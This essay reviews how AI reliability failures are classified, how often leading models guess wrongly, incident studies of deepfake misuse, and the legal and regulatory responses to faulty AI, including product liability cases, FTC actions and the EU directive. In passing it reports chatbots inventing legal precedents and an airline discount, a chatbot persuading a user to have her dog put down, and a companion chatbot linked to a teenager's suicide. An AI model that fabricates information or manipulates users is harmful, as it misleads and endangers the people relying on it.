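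Communication failures were easier to find. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The score was real but, as with Microsoft's translation software, it depended on a favourable comparison, and GPT-4 ranked substantially lower against people taking the exam for the first time. The result led some lawyers to use GPT-4 in their work, and some faced professional consequences for its errors.

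The first full report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), dropped the taxonomy and renamed the section "Reliability issues". Its table lists only three types of problem: made-up or misleading content, failures of common sense, and failures of contextual knowledge, such as outdated information. One example is a chatbot that told an airline's customers about a nonexistent discount for bereaved passengers. Design failures, attacks and false claims no longer have their own categories.

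Some of the 2022 argument survives in the text of the *International AI Safety Report*, which attributes unreliability mainly to technical limitations and to misconceptions about what models can do. It adds that developers have an incentive to release products before anyone has properly evaluated them, and that their claims are difficult to verify. But the new table sorts problems by what a user sees, which makes it less useful for working out who should fix them than the old one, which mostly sorted them by what went wrong. An invented discount, for example, might result from a poor model, careless testing or an airline that used a chatbot for the wrong job.

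The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has five categories, two of them specifically for AI agents and systems made up of several agents. It describes reliability problems as particularly acute for agents that operate in complex environments.

### How reliable the best models are in late 2026

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. If a model with that rate knew the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline the remaining 16, so it would be wrong on about 24% of all the questions, not 59%.

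In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Carbon was then first on the firm's overall index, so a model can be highly capable without guessing often.

Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to performance at work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

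Yet models of this generation succeed at tasks that very few people can do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so any wrong guesses along the way did no damage. Lean's community certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents has to check them personally. Whether a model "works" now depends largely on whether someone can easily check its answers.

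### Harm from systems that work

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of the taxonomy. The researchers took 499 incidents from two public collections, including AIAAIC, the source of the 2022 cases. All the incidents involved AI that generates text, images, audio or video. Two researchers practised together on a tenth of them, coded the rest separately and settled all disagreements by discussion.

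They started with the 2022 categories and made them more specific. For example, they derived three new categories from implementation failures, including hallucination. But many incidents arose from how people had used the technology, which the 2022 taxonomy hardly covers, so they added new categories for these. They ended up with 14 failure modes in four groups:

| Group | Total | Failure modes |
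|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), lack of robustness against adversarial prompts (19), failure of safety guardrails (13), failure of common sense (2) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25), resource demands (3) |
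| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about capabilities and limits (3) |

An incident could have several codes. When a lawyer gave a court precedents that a chatbot had invented, Li and colleagues coded both hallucination and improper use, because the lawyer should have checked. The group totals therefore add up to more than the 499 incidents. Within three of the groups, the failure modes add up to slightly more than that group's total, so the totals apparently count incidents rather than codes. If so, about 60% of the incidents involved a use-related failure, and 40% involved malicious use.

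Most of the malicious cases were deepfakes. Fraudsters imitated company executives, people made pornographic images of others without their knowledge, and political campaigners spread fake pictures. In general, the software did what its user asked. The coders recorded failed guardrails or adversarial prompts only 32 times in the whole study, so at least 166 of the 198 malicious cases have neither code. However, the coders had only public reports, which may not mention whether the developer had tried to prevent such uses.

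The other use-related codes are more mixed. Undisclosed or unwelcome use includes students who cheated with AI and an AI-generated picture that won an art competition, so the software evidently worked in those cases too. Improper use often involves a model that got something wrong.

Most incidents harmed people or groups who had not used the system, usually because of how someone else chose to use it. The most common cause of harm to users was hallucination. Better performance would therefore mainly protect users. It would do little for victims of deepfakes and might make things worse, since a more capable generator makes more convincing fakes.

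Li and colleagues warn that their numbers probably don't reflect how common each problem is. Deepfakes make good news stories, while companies have little reason to publicise faults found during development, and employees may hide their use of AI. Harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking, rarely appear as incidents. The coders also assumed the worst when a report didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down, the coders assumed that this was the wrong decision.

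A comparison with the 2022 paper also can't show that misuse has become more common. Raji and colleagues kept only failures of the technology, so they would have excluded successful deepfake scams, however many there were. Li and colleagues instead draw their contrast with older AI from a study by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was not malicious. Part of that difference may come from the methods, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents.

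Even so, 198 cases are enough to show that the taxonomy leaves out an important kind of harm. The newer term "reliability" doesn't solve the problem. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full international report, points out that reliability is related to safety but distinct from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intends. If a fraudster clones a voice with software made for audiobooks, the developer and the user intend different things, and the definition doesn't specify whose intention counts. An app built to make fake nude pictures of real people is fully reliable by this definition if it works as its developer and users intend.

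## What the paper recommends: audits, standards and existing law

Raji and colleagues think it is simpler to complain that an AI product does not work than that it is biased, because courts and regulators have long experience with defective products. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," they write. People who object to a biased algorithm often end up arguing about how anti-discrimination law applies to statistics, or calling for new legislation. The paper discusses US law but says that most other jurisdictions have similar laws.

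| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency | A misleading claim that matters to consumers; no need to prove intent or that anyone believed it | An order to stop, often with years of monitoring and fines for new violations |
| Unfair practices | FTC | Likely substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | The same |
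| Products liability | Anyone the product injured, including people who never bought it | A defect made the product unsafe and caused the injury | Damages from the producer or seller |
| Implied warranty of merchantability | The buyer and some third parties | The goods are unfit for their ordinary purpose | Roughly the price |
| Implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose | The buyer and some third parties | The seller knew the buyer's purpose, the buyer relied on the seller's judgement, and the goods did not suit that purpose | Roughly the price |
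| Fraud | Someone who relied on a false claim in good faith | The seller misrepresented the product knowingly or intentionally | Damages, sometimes punitive; possibly a criminal conviction |
| Discrimination law | People in a protected group that the tool disadvantages | The tool puts the group at a disadvantage and does not predict well enough to justify that | Liability for whoever used the tool |
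| Due process | People subject to a government decision | The decision was arbitrary | Usually a proper hearing or a new decision |

Other agencies cover particular fields. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, can force a recall. State attorneys general enforce state laws against deception, and California lets individuals sue to stop unlawful business conduct.

The unfairness test is easiest to meet when a tool is useless, because the seller then has no benefits to set against the injury.

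Raji and colleagues also say that using a model that does not measure what it should would "easily" expose the user to liability for discrimination. This goes too far, because a plaintiff first has to show that the tool disadvantages a protected group. A hiring tool that scores at random will usually pass the four-fifths rule, so the employer may never have to show that the tool predicts anything.

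### The case of Davone Jackson

RealPage sells landlords automated reports on prospective tenants. According to The New York Times' *How Automated Background Checks Freeze Out Renters* (2020), RealPage reported that Davone Jackson had two convictions for heroin trafficking in Kentucky and was on Wisconsin's sex offender registry. The records belonged to an Eric Jackson and a James Jackson. Davone Jackson lost his chance at low-income housing in Tennessee, and he and his nine-year-old daughter lived in a small motel room for nearly a year.

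Raji and colleagues mention Jackson at the start of their paper but don't apply the legal routes they discuss to his case, and most of them suit it badly. He did not buy the report, so the warranties would mainly help the landlord, who could recover roughly what it cost. A fraud claim fails because Jackson did not rely on anything RealPage told him, and because fraud requires a knowing lie, while the match was only careless. Jackson would not need to be the buyer to claim under products liability, but he lost a home rather than suffering a physical injury, and a court might decide that a report is information and not a product.

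Due process would help only if a public body had turned him down. For a discrimination claim, he would need evidence that the errors affected some groups more than others. They might have, since people with common surnames are easier to mix up and some surnames are much more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

The FTC's unfairness power fits better. Losing a home is a substantial injury, and a tenant can't avoid a screening company that the landlord chose. But Jackson could not use this power himself, and an order to stop would not compensate him.

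Regulators used the Fair Credit Reporting Act against RealPage, a law the paper's main text never mentions. The act requires companies that sell background reports to have "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", and it lets individuals sue. In 2018 RealPage agreed to pay $3 million to settle FTC charges under the act. The FTC described the payment as its largest civil penalty against a background screening company. It said RealPage had applied only limited filters to its search results and had not checked them for accuracy. The agency has also reached settlements over inaccurate tenant reports with AppFolio, for $4.25 million, and RentGrow, for $2.25 million.

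RealPage responded that the FTC had questioned only a "minuscule fraction" of its results. That may be true, but at an error rate of 0.1%, a company that screens a million tenants would still mislabel 1,000 of them. The act requires only that the company take reasonable care over accuracy, so it doesn't matter whether the product works overall. Jackson's case therefore supports the claim that existing law can deal with AI that does not work, but Congress wrote that law for a particular industry, and many other kinds of AI have no such statute.

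### Products liability since 2022

Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that defective software had never led to a products liability verdict. This was probably too strong, because in 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert witness blamed the software that controlled the throttle.

According to the paper, however, such verdicts were rare, partly because products liability applies most clearly to physical objects. Raji and colleagues knew of no court that had ruled software to be a product, apart from a passing comment in one appeal. Most harm from software had also been financial, such as work lost in a computer crash, and courts treat purely economic loss as a matter for contract law. Raji and colleagues expected these obstacles to shrink because people now recognise many concrete harms from AI, and because software inside a machine is part of a physical product.

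The legal scholar Bryan Choi pointed out that courts can't easily decide how much testing would have been enough, because nobody can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs. He borrowed a solution from car accident cases. Crashes are inevitable, but courts ask how much the car's design added to the harm.

Raji and colleagues answer that their cases are simpler, because a system that fails at its basic task should never have reached the market. They also point to the malfunction doctrine, which lets an injured person use circumstantial evidence to prove a defect when a product "fails to perform its manifestly intended function". The doctrine suits products such as brakes, where one failure under normal conditions suggests a defect. It is harder to apply to face recognition, because every system makes some false matches. The injured person would have to show that this one makes too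 many, which again raises Choi's question of how good is good enough.

Courts soon began to treat some software as a product. In September 2022, three months after the paper appeared, a Florida trial court ruled that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. A federal court in Florida cited that decision in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued Google and the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The companies argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. The court was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech, and let most of the claims proceed.

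According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the court treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia's complaints about design included the lack of age checks and the way the chatbots imitated human mannerisms. This distinction helps people who complain of missing safety features, but it may not help someone harmed by a false statement in a report or a chatbot's answer, because the failure is in the content. The case also involves more than whether AI works, since a companion chatbot that holds a teenager's attention may be doing exactly what its maker intended.

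In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle *Garcia* and several similar cases before *Garcia* reached a jury. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like the one in *Garcia* might give plaintiffs false hope. Courts still disagree about what counts as a product. In a California case about social media, the court ruled that the platforms were not products, but the plaintiffs won by proving negligence, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

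In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports.

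The jury's reasoning resembles Choi's approach, in that the driver's mistake did not excuse the car. But the verdict may be overturned on appeal. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the court to throw it out, and objected to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in cars. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Even if Tesla loses its appeal, the case will settle little about software that is not part of a machine, because a car is clearly a product.

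The European Union dealt with that question in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which defines software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Courts must presume that a product was defective if the injured person shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage, or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the injured person may need to show only that one is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

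One provision comes close to the paper's idea of functionality. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so. This would clearly apply to a smoke detector, and perhaps to a sepsis alarm such as Epic's.

However, the directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It would not cover the loss of a home alone, as in Jackson's case, or a bankruptcy caused by a faulty fraud detector. Many of the paper's worst cases involve losses of this kind.

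### Regulators after 2022

In February 2023, the FTC warned advertisers that it might ask whether they were exaggerating what their AI could do, and whether their products used AI at all. In September 2024, it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

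Another of the five cases was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed but false customer reviews. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, after a change of administration. The Rytr complaint was mainly about what users might do with a tool that worked, while DoNotPay had made a claim it could not support. The FTC's new leadership continued to pursue unsupported claims. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although tests on general content found it 53% accurate. So far, the FTC's power over deception has held up better than its attempt to restrict a tool that people could misuse.

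Prosecutors have also pursued companies that passed off human labour as AI, as ScaleFactor did. In April 2025 the US Justice Department charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. According to the indictment, he claimed that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere did the work by hand. This case is simpler than most that people harmed by a bad automated decision could bring, because the alleged victims were investors who had relied on the claims and could show what they had paid.

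The final EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as many hiring tools, to be appropriately accurate and robust, and their makers to state how accurate they are. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring tools and similar systems until December 2027 at the latest. The act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, cover systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and most systems that infer emotions at work or in schools. Legislators restricted emotion recognition partly because it may not work, and the act cites doubts about the science behind it.

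### Audits, standards and procurement

Because lawsuits usually come after the harm, Raji and colleagues recommend catching failures earlier with methods that other industries developed after their own crises. One is failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis, which they take from aerospace. Engineers list the ways each part could fail, what would happen next, and whether anything would detect the fault. For the Nest smoke detector, they would note that the sensor could mistake a movement for a wave and silence the alarm during a fire, and that nothing would detect the error. The analysis would reveal the missing safeguard before anyone sold the product.

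A company can do this analysis itself or hire a consultancy to audit the system against the company's own expectations. Raji and colleagues have doubts about both approaches because companies have a clear conflict of interest when they check themselves, rarely publish the results, and are not required to publish them. The paper calls self-regulation "far from adequate" but offers it as something organisations can start on immediately.

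Certification would let outsiders rely on a common standard, and the paper suggests existing safety standards as templates, including IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The worst combinations get the strictest requirements. This would work well for a braking system, but it is harder to see how engineers would rate the hazards of a chatbot that people use for homework, medical questions and legal research.

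Procurement looks more promising, because a buyer can demand evidence without waiting for a law or a standard. A hospital could refuse to pay for a sepsis model until someone had tested it on the hospital's own patients, and could use monitoring tools to check that it kept working. A state could demand similar evidence before using a formula like Idaho's. But the buyer has to know what to ask for, and is often not the one the system harms.

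Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that checking the technology is not enough. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that studies technology together with the people, procedures and organisations around it. In his view, a system can be unsafe with reliable components and safe with unreliable ones. Accurate face recognition, for example, can help someone persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying can still be safe because forecasters update them and pilots train for sudden changes.

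The weather example complicates Raji and colleagues' conclusion that products that do not work should not affect people's lives. It suggests that audits should check what happens when a product is wrong as well as how often it is wrong. Their own category of missing safety features already supports this. Dobbe also doubts that standards under the AI Act will do enough, because they focus on technical measures and the technology industry has strong influence over the bodies that write them. He thinks organisations should use simpler systems instead of general-purpose AI for many safety-critical jobs.

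Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes regulating engineers. They would need a licence to build commercial AI, would have to follow technical and ethical standards, and could lose their livelihood if they didn't. Her main example is the rush to build AI tools against COVID-19. Companies and researchers produced hundreds within months, some in four weeks, and later reviews found basic errors in the tools' training and testing. Under her proposal, such errors in a life-or-death tool would be malpractice.

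Sharma is less hopeful about the courts than Raji and colleagues, and notes that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies. Licensing engineers could give them a strong reason to refuse to release an untested product. But it would do nothing about failures outside engineering, such as Amazon's promotion of Rekognition with a low threshold, or officials' adoption of systems they don't know how to check.

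### What happens after reported failures

In *When AI Fails, What Works*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used 9,705 news articles from three incident repositories to study how people responded to AI incidents. They extracted the responses with a language model, which found one or more in 6,893 of the articles (71%). The other articles may not have mentioned any. They then sorted the responses using a list of recommended measures that other researchers had compiled from 13 published frameworks, and added categories for responses that did not fit.

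About 40% of the 23,994 labels fell into the new categories, which include withdrawing a product or feature, lawsuits and regulatory action, compensation, and denying responsibility. The published frameworks had left out much of what people do after something goes wrong. Despite its title, the study did not test which responses work. Many articles may also cover the same incident, and a company's apology and a court order can both count as responses.

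The cases suggest that existing law often holds the user of a faulty system responsible before its maker. Courts fined two New York lawyers a total of $5,000 for citing cases that a chatbot had invented, and a California firm had to pay $31,000 for a similar mistake. Air Canada had to pay about $482 after its chatbot misinformed a customer, and then suspended the chatbot. These penalties give users a reason to check what they rely on, but put much less pressure on the companies that build the models.
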